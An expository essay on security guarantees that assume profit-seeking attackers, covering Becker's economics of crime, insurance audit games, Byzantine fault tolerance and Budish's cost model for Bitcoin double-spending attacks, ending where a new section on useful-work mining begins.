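# Security that assumes attackers want profit, and how it holds against attackers with other costs and goals

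## How a security guarantee can rest on the attacker's profit

A profit-based guarantee is a claim that a system is safe because an attack would cost the attacker more than it would earn. Insurers, tax offices and the designers of digital currencies all rely on such guarantees. They set checks, fines and deposits so that cheating, though still possible, loses money on average, and they expect this to deter anyone who wants money.

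Some guarantees hold whatever the attacker wants. A steel bollard in front of a parking space keeps a car out whether the driver is late for work or has a grudge against the owner. It fails only against someone with the tools to remove it, so the owner has to consider what attackers can do but not their motives. A parking fine doesn't physically block any car. It deters a driver only when the risk of a ticket outweighs what the space is worth to that driver, so the city has to guess what drivers want and what they can afford.

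In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, the economist Gary Becker (1992) recalled driving to Columbia University in the 1960s, late for a student's oral examination. He weighed the likelihood and size of a fine against the price of a parking lot, then parked illegally on the street. He didn't get a ticket. As he walked to the examination room, it occurred to him that the city had probably done a similar calculation, deciding how often to inspect and how much to fine by estimating how drivers like him would weigh the risk.

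### Becker's account of crime

The theory that grew from this appeared in a 1968 essay by Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). It assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds that of the outside option, which is what the person could do with the same time and resources without offending. Expected utility is the sum of the values a person puts on the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Other theories of the day explained crime by inherited traits, upbringing or disenchantment with society, while Becker held that offenders have the same basic motivation as everybody else but different costs and benefits.

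In symbols, the expected utility of an offence is

EU = p·u(Y − f) + (1 − p)·u(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, Y the offender's income from the offence, and u the function that turns money into utility. Becker counted Y as income "monetary plus psychic", so the satisfaction of hurting an enemy belongs in it alongside the cash. A prison term enters f as lost earnings plus the value the prisoner puts on lost freedom. The same sentence therefore costs more to a person who could earn more outside.

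An economics textbook from Macmillan calculates the expected punishment for car theft in Minnesota. A thief who could earn $3,000 a month loses $81,000 in income during 27 months in prison. The chance of going to prison is about 19%, so the expected punishment is $15,479, and stealing a car worth $20,000 looks profitable. Most people would lose far more than $81,000, since a conviction also damages reputation, family life and later job prospects. The same prison sentence is therefore a smaller penalty for people who have less to lose.

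Becker also asked which deterrent would be cheapest. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves deterrence unchanged and saves money on police and courts. The same reasoning favours a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. Becker doubted that real offenders think this way. Estimates from American state data on seven felonies suggested that the chance of conviction usually deters more than the size of the punishment, which in his model means that offenders like risk. Rare, heavy penalties do save money, but a designer who relies on them makes the whole guarantee depend on being able to collect them.

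### The attacker's expected gain

For security it helps to split Becker's income and punishment into parts that can change separately. An attacker's expected gain from one attempt is then

U = (1 − q)g − qF − c + v

The gain from an undetected attack is g, and q is the chance of detection, so the average takings are (1 − q)g. F is the penalty for being detected. The attacker pays c for each attempt, whether or not it works. The last term, v, is the value the attacker puts on the disruption itself, assumed here to come with every attempt. All of these except q are amounts of money. The formula follows from Becker's if the attacker cares only about averages and, when detected, both loses the takings and pays the penalty.

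A profit-seeking attacker, who attacks only when they expect to gain more money than they lose, has v = 0. If their best alternative is worth nothing, they stay away whenever U is negative. If they could earn $100 honestly in the same time, they attack only when U exceeds $100.

Suppose an insurer detects 4% of false claims and the penalty is $20,000. Someone who files a false claim for $1,000 keeps $960 on average, expects to pay $800 in penalties, and spends $200 worth of time forging documents and handling phone calls. The expected loss is $40, so the insurer has a working deterrent even though it catches very few people.

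Changing one term at a time, with the rest held at their first values, gives the following.

| Case | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 960 − 800 − 200 | −$40 |
| AI does the work, c = $2 | 960 − 800 − 2 | +$158 |
| Disruption worth $50 to the attacker, v = $50 | 960 − 800 − 200 + 50 | +$10 |
| No way to collect the penalty, F = 0 | 960 − 0 − 200 | +$760 |

The deterrent fails whenever labour costs less than $160 per claim. A claimant who could make a thousand such claims at $2 each would expect a profit of $158,000, although that many similar claims would probably catch the insurer's attention and raise q. In the third row, the attacker loses an average of $40 but goes ahead anyway because the nuisance is worth more than that to them. Such an attacker is a saboteur, someone who values the damage itself, whether or not it brings money.

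The result in the last row depends on whether anyone can collect the penalty. A claimant with no assets, a false name or a home in a country that will not cooperate may never have to pay the $20,000. If detected, this claimant still loses the $1,000, so the takings stay at $960. The deterrent can fail even without complete immunity, because it stops working once the claimant puts the chance of having to pay after detection below 95%.

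An insurer could answer that a $40 margin is too thin and double the penalty to $40,000. The original claim's expected profit would then fall to −$840, and neither AI labour (−$642) nor $50 worth of spite (−$790) would make the claim worthwhile. But the larger penalty would not deter a claimant who cannot be made to pay it, and who would still expect to gain $760.

### Honest, profit-seeking and Byzantine parties

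Computer scientists who design systems that strangers share classify participants by how much they assume about them. An honest party follows the rules even when breaking them would be profitable. A profit-seeking party, which the literature often calls "rational", breaks the rules when that earns more than following them. The designer assumes nothing about a Byzantine party, which may be broken, hijacked or malicious.

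The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city. They can talk only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals must reach agreement "regardless of what the traitors do". With ordinary messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

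Three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant says the commander ordered "retreat". Either of them could be lying, and the first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. Four generals can cope with one traitor, and in general it takes 3m + 1 generals to cope with m traitors. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because they prevent anyone from misreporting an order.

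The Byzantine guarantee depends on how many parties turn traitor, whatever their reasons. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, explain why designers are tempted to assume instead that participants seek profit. Systems built on that assumption are simpler and faster, because they don't have to defend against people who would pay money merely to cause chaos. Designers also hope to tolerate misbehaviour by more of the participants, perhaps half or even all of them, while the Byzantine limit is a third.

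Some designs allow for both profit-seeking participants and Byzantine ones, who may deviate from the protocol for any reason. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, built a backup service in which users store one another's files. It tolerated any number of selfish users, as long as no more than (n − 2)/3 of the n participants were Byzantine. A group of eleven could therefore include up to three Byzantine participants. The service also needed a trusted authority to decide who could join and to tie each account to a real person, so that penalties would fall on someone identifiable.

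### Blockchains, stakes, audits and entry costs

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share, with no bank or government in charge. Bitcoin was the first currency to run on one that anyone could join anonymously. Digital assets were worth a total of $1.71 trillion on December 6, 2026, according to *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

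Digital money needs a way to stop owners from spending the same coin twice. In *Bitcoin* (2008), the pseudonymous Nakamoto proposed that the network gather transactions into blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the block before it. To add a block, a computer must solve a puzzle by trial and error, which is called proof of work. It receives new coins in return. When two versions of the record compete, the network accepts the longer one. Anyone who wants to erase an old payment must therefore redo the work on its block and all later ones, and overtake the rest of the network. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the computing power has about a 0.02% chance of reversing a payment once six more blocks follow it.

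An attacker who takes control of more than half the computing power in order to rewrite or block the record would eventually succeed. This is called a majority attack. Nakamoto assumed that honest participants hold the majority, a condition similar to requiring that two-thirds of the generals be loyal. Nakamoto also argued that a greedy attacker with that much power "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", since he could use it to earn new coins, while cheating would undermine his own wealth.

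*Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) argues that it is a mistake to assume an honest majority. Anyone can join Bitcoin anonymously, so one has to ask how much a majority would be worth to someone and how much it would cost to acquire. The paper compares Bitcoin to a bank. Someone planning to rob an ordinary bank must reckon with the guards, then police reinforcements, then the risk of prison. Bitcoin in its pure form has only the guards, so it must employ a very large number of them at all times. In the formula, qF is missing, so c alone has to deter the attack.

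Stake is an attempt to restore qF. In proof of stake, participants lock up a deposit, and the system confiscates some or all of it after provable misconduct, which is known as slashing. Ethereum, a blockchain that switched to this method in 2022, requires a deposit of 32 ETH, its own currency. According to its documentation, *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, an offender slashed alone may lose about 1% of the stake, while offenders slashed in a mass event may lose all of it. Because the deposit is collected in advance, the system can penalize an anonymous attacker whom no court could find, but it can never take more than the attacker put in. Designers of markets for AI agents use the same reasoning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such markets, shows that bribing a randomly chosen panel of judges loses money once each judge's bond is large enough relative to the gain.

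Audits deter false claims by changing q. An insurer or a tax office checks some of the claims it receives and punishes people whose claims it finds to be false. How often it must check to deter them depends on g, F and c. Becker noted that the same analysis covers tax evasion, insider trading and breaches of clean air laws, because few laws are obeyed without enforcement.

A system can raise c by imposing an entry cost, such as a fee to join or some computing work for each message. Hashcash, the scheme on which Nakamoto modelled Bitcoin's puzzle, requires computing work. In the mailing-list thread that Nakamoto opened with *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, a correspondent objected that Hashcash could not work on the internet of the day, because criminals routinely ran 100,000 or more hijacked machines. The owners of those machines, rather than the criminals, bore the cost of the computing. Nakamoto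 replied that Bitcoin needed the honest participants together to have more computing power than any single attacker, which is a weaker requirement than having more than all the criminals combined.

### Rational attackers outside the guarantee

A system described as "secure against rational attackers" may still be vulnerable to people who want something other than profit, because economists count many of them as rational too. In Becker's lecture, people maximise their welfare as they themselves conceive it, and they may be selfish, altruistic, loyal or spiteful. The claimant who loses $40 to cause $50 worth of disruption is rational in this sense, but the insurer overlooked this person by setting v at zero.

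Aiyer and colleagues define a rational participant as one that maximises a *known* utility function. A Byzantine participant may be malfunctioning, or "may just be optimizing for an unknown utility function", such as one that values harm to the system or its users. On this reading, even a sane attacker is Byzantine if the designer doesn't know its aims. They also class rational participants who collude as Byzantine, so participants who want only money can fall outside the guarantee by working together.

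More recent definitions carry the same restriction. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026), on systems that publish random numbers for others to rely on, calls a system economically secure when no adversary "in the considered class" can profit by deviating from honest behaviour. The guarantee depends on which adversaries are in that class, and a hostile government that wants a currency to fail is probably not one of them.

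An attacker who wants only profit may still have reason to damage the system. *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) points out that an attack that drives down a cryptocurrency's value can be profitable if the attacker has bet on the fall by selling the currency short. A designer who counts only the money inside the system will misjudge g in this case.

Adding v to the sum and setting the penalties higher works up to a point, as the doubled insurance fine showed. But a thief's takings are roughly limited by the money there is to take, and there is no comparable limit on what someone might give to see a rival's payment system stop. The designer can only guess at v, because it depends on the motives of people they have never met.

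Large systems that rely on the profit assumption do keep running, which counts in its favour. Ford and Böhme list attacks on cryptocurrencies that should be profitable in theory, but concede that these are rarely seen in large deployed systems, and attribute this to frictions such as risk aversion and other costs. Their criticism also doesn't apply to closed systems whose members have known identities and contracts with one another, because those members can be sued. It may not apply to a national currency open only to citizens with verified identities either, because the police can expect to find the offender.

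## Game theory of audits and penalties

The insurance example treated the 4% chance of detection as fixed. In practice, the insurer decides how many claims to check, each check costs money, and claimants consider the insurer's habits when deciding what to file. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may gain by breaking the rules. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s and describe later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

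### When both sides choose at once

Suppose an audit costs the insurer $50 and always exposes a false claim, which saves the $1,000 payout. The state keeps any fine. As before, forging a claim takes $200 worth of the claimant's time, and the penalty on detection is $20,000. There are four possible results, ignoring payouts on honest claims, which the insurer owes anyway.

| | Insurer audits | Insurer does not audit |
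|---|---|---|
| False claim | Claimant −$20,200, insurer −$50 | Claimant +$800, insurer −$1,000 |
| Honest claim | Claimant $0, insurer −$50 | Claimant $0, insurer $0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the insurer audited every claim, nobody would cheat, and the insurer would spend $50 per audit to find nothing. If it then stopped auditing, cheating would pay $800, so claimants would start cheating and audits would be worth the money again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random with particular probabilities. A player will randomise only when indifferent between its options, so each side's probability must make the other side indifferent.

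Let x be the share of claims that are false. Auditing costs the insurer $50 per claim and not auditing costs $1,000x on average, so the insurer is indifferent when x is 5%. If audits always work, the audit rate is the same as q, the chance of detection. A false claim then brings 800 − 21,000q on average, which is zero when q is 3.8%. In general,

x = k/r and q = (g − c)/(g + F)

where k is the cost of an audit and r is the loss it prevents when the claim is false.

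The formula for x includes nothing about the claimant, so if the state doubles the fine to $40,000, the audit rate falls to 2.0% but the share of false claims stays at 5%. The higher fine makes cheating less attractive, which lets the insurer audit less until cheating is as attractive as before. Claimants still expect to gain nothing from cheating, and the insurer still loses $50 per claim because undetected fraud cancels out its savings on audits.

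In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) solve the game without c and credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with making it famous. Tsebelis used the game to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as if they were a fixed risk, like the weather.

Cheaper labour doesn't change the amount of fraud either. If AI cuts c to $2, the audit rate rises to 4.8%, but 5% of claims are still false. Cheaper audits do reduce fraud in this game. If each audit costs $5, the share of false claims drops to 0.5%.

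The paradox depends on fragile assumptions. If the insurer kept the fine, catching a false claim would be worth $21,000 to it instead of $1,000. The share of false claims would fall to 0.24%, and doubling the fine would roughly halve that share. *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) shows that even when both sides move at once, the paradox holds only if the choices are discrete (such as audit or don't audit) and the change in payoffs is small enough.

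Ishikawa and Fontanari question whether real populations settle into the equilibrium. The citizens and inspectors in their simulations copy peers who did better, without calculating anything. In a very large population, the rates of crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the equilibrium. In a smaller one, chance eventually ends the cycle in a state where everybody does the same thing, and high penalties make that state more likely to be free of crime. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from the crime also work well, and intermediate penalties work worst.

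When inspectors are very scarce, the size of the penalty makes no difference in these simulations. If crime starts out rarer than k/r, inspecting brings a net loss, so the few inspectors stop and crime takes over. This result depends on people learning only by imitation, since no inspector is left to copy once the last one stops. A real insurer could order its staff to start auditing again.

### Announcing the audit rate

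An insurer can also move first by announcing an audit rate and sticking to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes an inspector who decides when to inspect using a roulette wheel or another random device with a verifiable probability. If the insurer commits to auditing 4% of claims, cheating loses money, so claimants stay honest. The audits cost the insurer $2 per claim, compared with the $50 per claim it lost when both sides chose at the same time.

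The best audit rate to announce is 3.8%, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. At that rate a claimant is indifferent between cheating and complying, and might cheat. But the insurer could prevent this by raising the rate slightly, so in the equilibrium of this game the claimant complies. Claimants expect to gain nothing from cheating with or without the announcement, and the insurer gets the whole benefit of announcing.

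Penalties now work as most people expect. Doubling the fine lets the insurer halve its audits while claims stay honest. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen argue similarly that, in public policy, the claim that incentives don't matter fails when the policy-maker moves first. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) also find that announcing the inspection procedure in advance leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

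The insurer may find it hard to keep its promise. Once all claims are honest, every audit spends $50 and finds no fraud, so a manager under pressure to save money will want to skip some. If claimants suspect this, the announcement won't deter them, and both sides return to the first game, where 5% of claims are false. The insurer therefore needs a way to commit itself to the audits, such as a lottery that outsiders can check or a law that requires them.

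Commitment also weakens when inspections can run out, a problem nuclear inspectors face too. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two weeks, the other party can see whether it has happened, and the penalty is twenty times the gain from a violation. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first week with a probability of 1 in 22, and otherwise in the second. The other party then complies in the first week. If the inspector visits that week, the other party knows that nobody will return and breaks the rules in the second.

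### The lowest rate that deters

An attacker whose outside option is worth nothing has no reason to attack when the expected gain, (1 − q)g − qF − c + v, is zero or less. Moving the terms with q to one side gives

q ≥ (g + v − c)/(g + F)

The numerator is what an attacker would gain from an unchecked attempt. The denominator is what the attacker loses if detected, which is the takings plus the penalty. With the insurance figures, the lowest rates that deter an attacker are as follows.

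| Attacker | $20,000 penalty collectable | No collectable penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour, c = $200 | 3.8% | 80% |
| AI labour, c = $2 | 4.8% | 99.8% |
| AI labour, disruption worth $50 | 5.0% | None |

Cheap labour has little effect on the required audit rate when the penalty is large and collectable. The attacker saves $198 per claim, but the formula divides that by $21,000, so the required rate rises by less than one percentage point. Even if labour were free, the rate would be 4.8%, so an insurer that was auditing 4% of claims would have to audit only a few more.

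If no penalty can be collected, an attacker who is caught loses only the $1,000 payout. The insurer must then audit 80% of claims to deter someone who forges by hand, and nearly all of them to deter someone who uses AI. If audits detect only half of the false claims they examine, the insurer has to double every rate in the table. It can afford to double a rate of 3.8%, but doubling a rate of 80% would require auditing more claims than it receives.

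The required audit rate rises by one percentage point for every $210 of value, v, that a saboteur places on the disruption. Once v exceeds F + c, the required rate is above 100%, so no audit rate deters the saboteur. That threshold is $20,200 with a collectable penalty and human labour, but only $2 with AI labour and no collectable penalty.

This limit assumes that the saboteur enjoys the disruption even when the insurer detects the attempt. If the audit comes early enough to prevent the disruption, the required rate becomes

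q ≥ (g + v − c)/(g + v + F)

which stays below 100% as long as the attacker has anything at all to lose. It can still be very high. Someone who values the disruption at $1 million and faces the full $20,000 penalty would stay away only if the insurer checked about 98% of claims in time.

### More claims than auditors

At a constant audit rate, the number of audits rises with the number of claims. At 4.8%, a thousand claims require 48 audits, which cost $2,400, and a hundred thousand claims require 4,800 audits, which cost $240,000. Attackers can afford to submit that many because cheaper labour has cut the cost of forging a claim from $200 to $2.

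If the deterrent works, most of these false claims never arrive, but the insurer must be able to audit them if they do. If it has staff for only 48 audits and 100,000 claims arrive, its audit rate drops to 0.048%, and a false claim brings an average of $988. Each claimant is unlikely to be caught because so many others are cheating too, so the same staff could deter a small group but not a large one.

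*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out where this breakdown begins. Its model covers many kinds of misreporting. People belong to categories, such as levels of wealth, and an agency pays them according to the category they report. One example is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces how often it will audit each category, and people then choose the report that pays them best.

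In this model, a false report is worth the same to everyone who makes it, whatever their true category. All liars therefore choose the false report that pays best after allowing for the risk of an audit. People lie if their honest payment is less than that report is worth to them, and tell the truth if it is more.

If the agency has a fixed budget, everyone reporting the best-paid category is an equilibrium whenever the number of audits is at most nβ. Here n is the number of people, and β is the difference in pay between the top two categories divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the top one. If these categories pay $1,000 and $2,000, and an audited liar loses $20,000 in all, β is 5%. To prevent this equilibrium, the agency then needs more than 50 audits for a thousand people and more than 5,000 for a hundred thousand, however it chooses whom to audit.

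The change from honesty to fraud can be abrupt. In an example from Das and colleagues, everybody lies if the agency audits less than 25% of the reports of the higher category, and everybody tells the truth if it audits more. At exactly 25%, people could do either, and the agency's payoff in the worst case is 0.25. Just above that rate, its payoff is almost 1.875. Slightly overestimating the required rate wastes a few audits, but slightly underestimating it loses the agency most of its payoff, which is a good reason to leave a margin when g, c or v is uncertain.

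Higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the agency here, because it commits to its audit rates first. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve those rates without changing anyone's incentives, and so spend less on audits.

### Choosing what to audit and how hard to punish

In the models so far, the penalty was set outside the model and all claims of a given kind looked alike. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the auditor choose both the targets and the punishment. Its main example is a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital announces how likely it is to audit each record and how large the fine will be, and a profit-seeking employee picks the record that offers the best return. The model can represent obeying the rules as an imaginary record with no gain and no penalty.

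Suppose the hospital can audit one of two files each week. A celebrity's file is worth $900 to a dishonest employee and a neighbour's is worth $400. Without fines, the most protective plan is to audit the celebrity's file 69% of the time and the neighbour's 31%, which leaves the employee an expected gain of $277 from either. With a $600 fine, the hospital can reduce the expected gain from both files to zero by auditing the celebrity's 60% of the time and the neighbour's 40%. Any smaller fine would leave an expected gain from at least one file.

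Becker's argument for rare, heavy penalties would favour a much larger fine, but in this model a larger fine also harms the hospital. The loss is proportional to the fine and occurs whether or not anyone breaks the rules, because a harsh policy makes honest staff fearful too. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues add the cost of keeping spare employees in case the hospital has to suspend someone. A fine above $600 would increase these losses without deterring any more snooping, so the hospital should choose $600, or less if it would rather tolerate some snooping than a more fearful workplace.

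Finding the best plan for many files is harder. For each file, the 2013 method finds the audit probabilities and fine that are best for the hospital, assuming that file is the one the employee would choose. It then picks the best of these plans. Because the fine multiplies the audit probabilities, a search that adjusts the fine gradually may stop at a fine that isn't the best. Blocki and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a plan as close to the best as the hospital wants.

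The hospital can publish the plan without weakening it, as a cryptographer can publish an algorithm. But the plan depends on knowing what employees want. At the published rates, an employee who values exposing the celebrity at an extra $100 expects to gain $100. An employee who has already resigned, and whom the hospital can't fine, expects to gain $360 from the celebrity's file.

An inexpensive initial screening can help an auditor make better use of a limited number of audits. In *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, Liu and Shen add a stage in which the auditor searches for clues before deciding what to audit. In their experiments, even a small budget for this stage helps the auditor markedly. Suppose a quick screening flags 80% of false insurance claims and 5% of honest ones. An insurer that audited only the flagged claims would detect 80% of the fraud and leave 95% of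 honest claims unaudited.

That would deter a human forger even if no penalty could be collected. But the model assumes a fixed chance of finding a clue. An attacker who can test many versions of a claim and learn which ones pass the screening would lower the 80%.

### Audits for an opponent with unknown motives

An auditor who doesn't know what the opponent wants can try to assume nothing about its goals, as with a Byzantine attacker. In *Regret Minimizing Audits*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues design a mechanism for this case. Their opponent need not be rational, knows how the mechanism works, and can adapt to it. The only restriction is a cap on how many actions of each type the opponent can take in a round.

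The mechanism is designed to keep regret low. Regret is the difference between the auditor's average loss and the average loss from the best fixed plan, chosen knowing how many violations of each type occurred. If the best fixed plan is to spend 40% of the budget on celebrities' records and 60% on the rest, the auditor's choices should approach that division over time. The mechanism gives each possible plan a weight and picks plans at random in proportion to their weights. After each round, it raises the weights of plans that did better than average and lowers the others.

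With N possible plans and T rounds, regret is at most about

2√(2 ln N / T)

The bound approaches zero slowly. If losses range from 0 to 1 and the auditor chooses among ten plans every week, it is about 0.60 after a year and 0.19 after ten years. The auditor may do better than the bound, but an attacker who needs only a few weeks can strike long before the bound is low enough to be useful.

A subtler drawback is that regret measures the plan against the violations that happened and ignores those another plan would have deterred. Suppose an insurer's 4% audit rate keeps every claimant honest. In hindsight, the cheapest plan against those honest claims would have been no audits. A regret-minimising insurer therefore learns to audit less, and fraud returns. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* that the mechanism may be "far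 from optimal" when the adversary is rational or nearly so. An adversary that is nearly rational, meaning rational most of the time, usually gives up when inspection and punishment levels are high.

They therefore define a kind of regret that takes the opponent's reactions into account. It suits an opponent who adapts for a limited number of rounds and then starts afresh, as a series of temporary employees would. An algorithm can minimise this regret in principle, but they prove that no efficient algorithm can do so in general unless the complexity classes NP and RP are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not. No regret-minimising algorithm exists for these games against an opponent who remembers everything and never stops adapting.

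Das and colleagues also offer a version for an agency that has to learn, but this agency learns how many people belong to each category, and the numbers may change in every round. It already knows what each report pays, what each penalty costs and how people will respond. The agents in the title are "adversarial" only in that, when several patterns of reporting are equally stable, they settle on the one that is worst for the agency. They never give up money to hurt it.

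The model also requires every penalty to be at least as large as the payment for the false report, so nobody certain of an audit would gain by lying. Ishikawa and Fontanari make a similar assumption. This assumption excludes the saboteur whose v exceeds F + c, whom no audit rate deters.

An auditor could instead guess an upper limit for v and audit enough to deter anyone below it. In the insurance example, with human labour and a collectable penalty, allowing for grudges worth up to $5,000 raises the required audit rate from 3.8% to 27.6%. The insurer would then pay for seven times as many audits, almost all of them on honest claims, and someone with a $6,000 grudge would still come out $1,000 ahead.

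## Economic models of blockchain security

Bitcoin has no one to investigate attacks or fine attackers, so its security depends on how much an attack costs. An insurer, by contrast, can deter fraud with a fine that honest customers never pay. Economists have studied how large the cost of an attack is, who pays for it, and whether a blockchain can add its own penalty.

### Nakamoto's greedy attacker

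Miners run computers to add blocks to a blockchain. Nakamoto expected a greedy attacker with most of the computing power to mine honestly, because theft would undermine the attacker's own wealth. Nakamoto treated stealing and mining as alternatives, but an attacker who replaces part of the blockchain also adds blocks and earns new coins for them. Theft therefore costs the attacker something extra only if it lowers the currency's price. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) say the evidence that such attacks crash the price is weak.

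Early game theory didn't settle whether miners would follow Bitcoin's rules. In *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013) showed that following the rules is an equilibrium: no miner gains by being the only one to deviate. But they also found infinitely many equilibria in which miners behave differently. Like others at the time, they assumed that every miner was small, so their analysis excludes the large attacker Nakamoto had in mind.

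### Budish's three equations

Budish begins with how much computing power honest miners will supply. Let N be the number of units of computing power on the network and p_block the payment for adding a block. Budish uses c for the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to add a block, about ten minutes, so this c is not the cost of an attempt from the insurance example. Because anyone can start or stop mining, total spending settles at the level of the payment:

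N·c = p_block

If miners were spending $200,000 to earn $250,000, newcomers would join until the profit was gone.

Now suppose an outsider arrives with A times as much computing power as all the honest miners, where A is greater than 1, and needs t blocks' worth of time to complete an attack. The attack costs A·t·N·c. If it is worth V_attack, it fails to pay when

A·t·N·c > V_attack

The honest miners' spending, N·c, appears in both conditions. Replacing it with p_block gives

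p_block > V_attack / (A·t)

The network must therefore pay miners an amount per block that is large relative to the total an attacker could gain from one attack.

Budish quantifies this with a double-spending attack. The attacker sells coins, perhaps on an exchange, and waits for the buyers to pay in dollars. Meanwhile, the attacker secretly builds another version of the record, in which the same coins go to another of the attacker's accounts. Once the secret version is longer than the public one, the attacker publishes it and the network accepts it, leaving the attacker with both the dollars and the coins.

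In Budish's base case, the attacker spends an hour selling and another hour waiting for the last buyers to pay. The attack is cheapest with 1.43 times the honest miners' power, or 59% of the total once the attacker joins. It then lasts 14 blocks on average, so A·t, the attacker's relative power multiplied by the attack's length, is 20. Bitcoin paid miners about $250,000 per block in the years before the paper, so the attack would cost $5 million, and a thief would have to steal more than that to profit.

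A bare majority would be a poor choice for this attack, although people often call it a "51% attack". An attacker with 51% of the power gains on the honest miners so slowly that the attack takes 57 blocks on average and costs nearly $15 million. Budish suggests that the name may have misled people about how expensive an attack is.

Deterring larger thefts requires larger payments to miners. With about 2,000 transactions per block, the base case gives these figures:

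| Value of attack deterred | Payment per block | Payment per year | Cost per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $250,000 | $13 billion | $125 |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $2.6 trillion | $25,000 |
| $40 billion | $2 billion | $105 trillion | $1 million |

The last yearly figure is about the size of the world economy in 2023. In Budish's argument, Bitcoin needs these payments only if people use it for transactions large enough to make these attacks possible.

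### Why the cost keeps pace with the prize

In the table, an attack worth 200 times as much requires payments 200 times as large. Most kinds of security don't require spending to rise in proportion to the value of an attack. A longer cryptographic key takes slightly more computation to use but vastly more to break. Police and courts can protect thousands of banks at once because criminals rarely attack all of them on the same day. The threat of prison also deters people without having to be carried out.

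Miners' spending protects recent payments only while it continues. Honest miners have to keep spending all year, but an attacker only has to outspend them for a couple of hours. Without a penalty for attacks, the only way to raise an attacker's costs is to pay honest miners more.

Longer waits make an attack more expensive. If selling and waiting took a week in all, an attack would cost about $275 million at the same block payment. But deterring a $10 billion theft would still take $478 billion a year, and users would have to wait days for their money. Putting a thousand times as many transactions in each block would cut the cost per transaction in the $1 billion case from $25,000 to $25, but it might also let an attacker steal more at once.

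Even the $5 million may be an overestimate, because it ignores what the attacker earns. When the secret version becomes the official record, the attacker collects the payments for about 20 blocks, also worth $5 million. The net cost is zero if the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the currency's price doesn't fall, and the puzzles don't become harder during the attack. Budish considers this case unrealistic but useful as a benchmark. If the attacker's costs were 20% above those of honest miners, the attacker would lose $1 million.

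### Losing the machines

So far the attacker pays only to run the machines, but Budish allows one exception. Since 2013, most Bitcoin miners have used chips that can only solve Bitcoin's puzzles. If an attack made these chips worthless, the attacker would lose the price of the machines as well as a few hours of running costs. This could explain why nobody has exploited such a cheap attack on the largest currencies.

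The cost of a unit of computing power has two parts:

c = rC + η

C is the price of the machine, r is the rate of interest and depreciation per block, and η is the cost of electricity. Budish estimates that capital accounts for 40% of the total, so $100,000 of each $250,000 payment covers the machines. He puts interest and depreciation at 50% a year, or about 0.0008% per block. Dividing $100,000 by 0.0008% gives $12.5 billion for all the machines on the network, close to their retail price.

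An outsider who had to match the honest miners' machines and then lost them all would therefore lose $12.5 billion instead of $5 million, a 2,500-fold increase. The difference is so large because each block payment covers ten minutes of a machine's working life, while the attacker loses all the years the machine had left. Deterring a $1 billion attack would then cost about $1 billion a year instead of $2.6 trillion.

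An attack might frighten users and make the currency collapse, which would leave the attacker's machines worthless. Electricity takes $150,000 of each $250,000 payment, leaving $100,000 for the machines. If the currency's price fell by 20%, that amount would drop to $50,000 and the machines would lose half their value. A 40% fall would be enough to make them worthless.

But a collapse also hurts honest miners and everyone who holds the currency, which is what a saboteur wants. A thief hoping to steal $1 billion won't sacrifice $12.5 billion worth of machines, but a hostile government that would pay $15 billion to see Bitcoin fail might, and so might someone who had bet heavily on the price falling. All bitcoins together have been worth as much as $1.4 trillion, so the damage could far exceed the price of the machines.

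If users would stay calm after an attack, a thief keeps the machines and the cost of the attack returns to about $5 million. If users would panic, thieves have good reason to stay away, but anyone who wants to destroy the currency can do so by attacking it. Budish calls relying on the threat of collapse "hardly reassuring".

Users could instead agree to change the puzzle after an attack, making every existing mining chip useless. This would punish honest miners along with the attacker, and it may work only once. Until someone designed chips specialised for the new puzzle, miners would use ordinary computers, which keep their value whatever happens to the currency. Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, made this objection in 2016, noting that the attacker could then attack repeatedly.

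### Mining that does useful work

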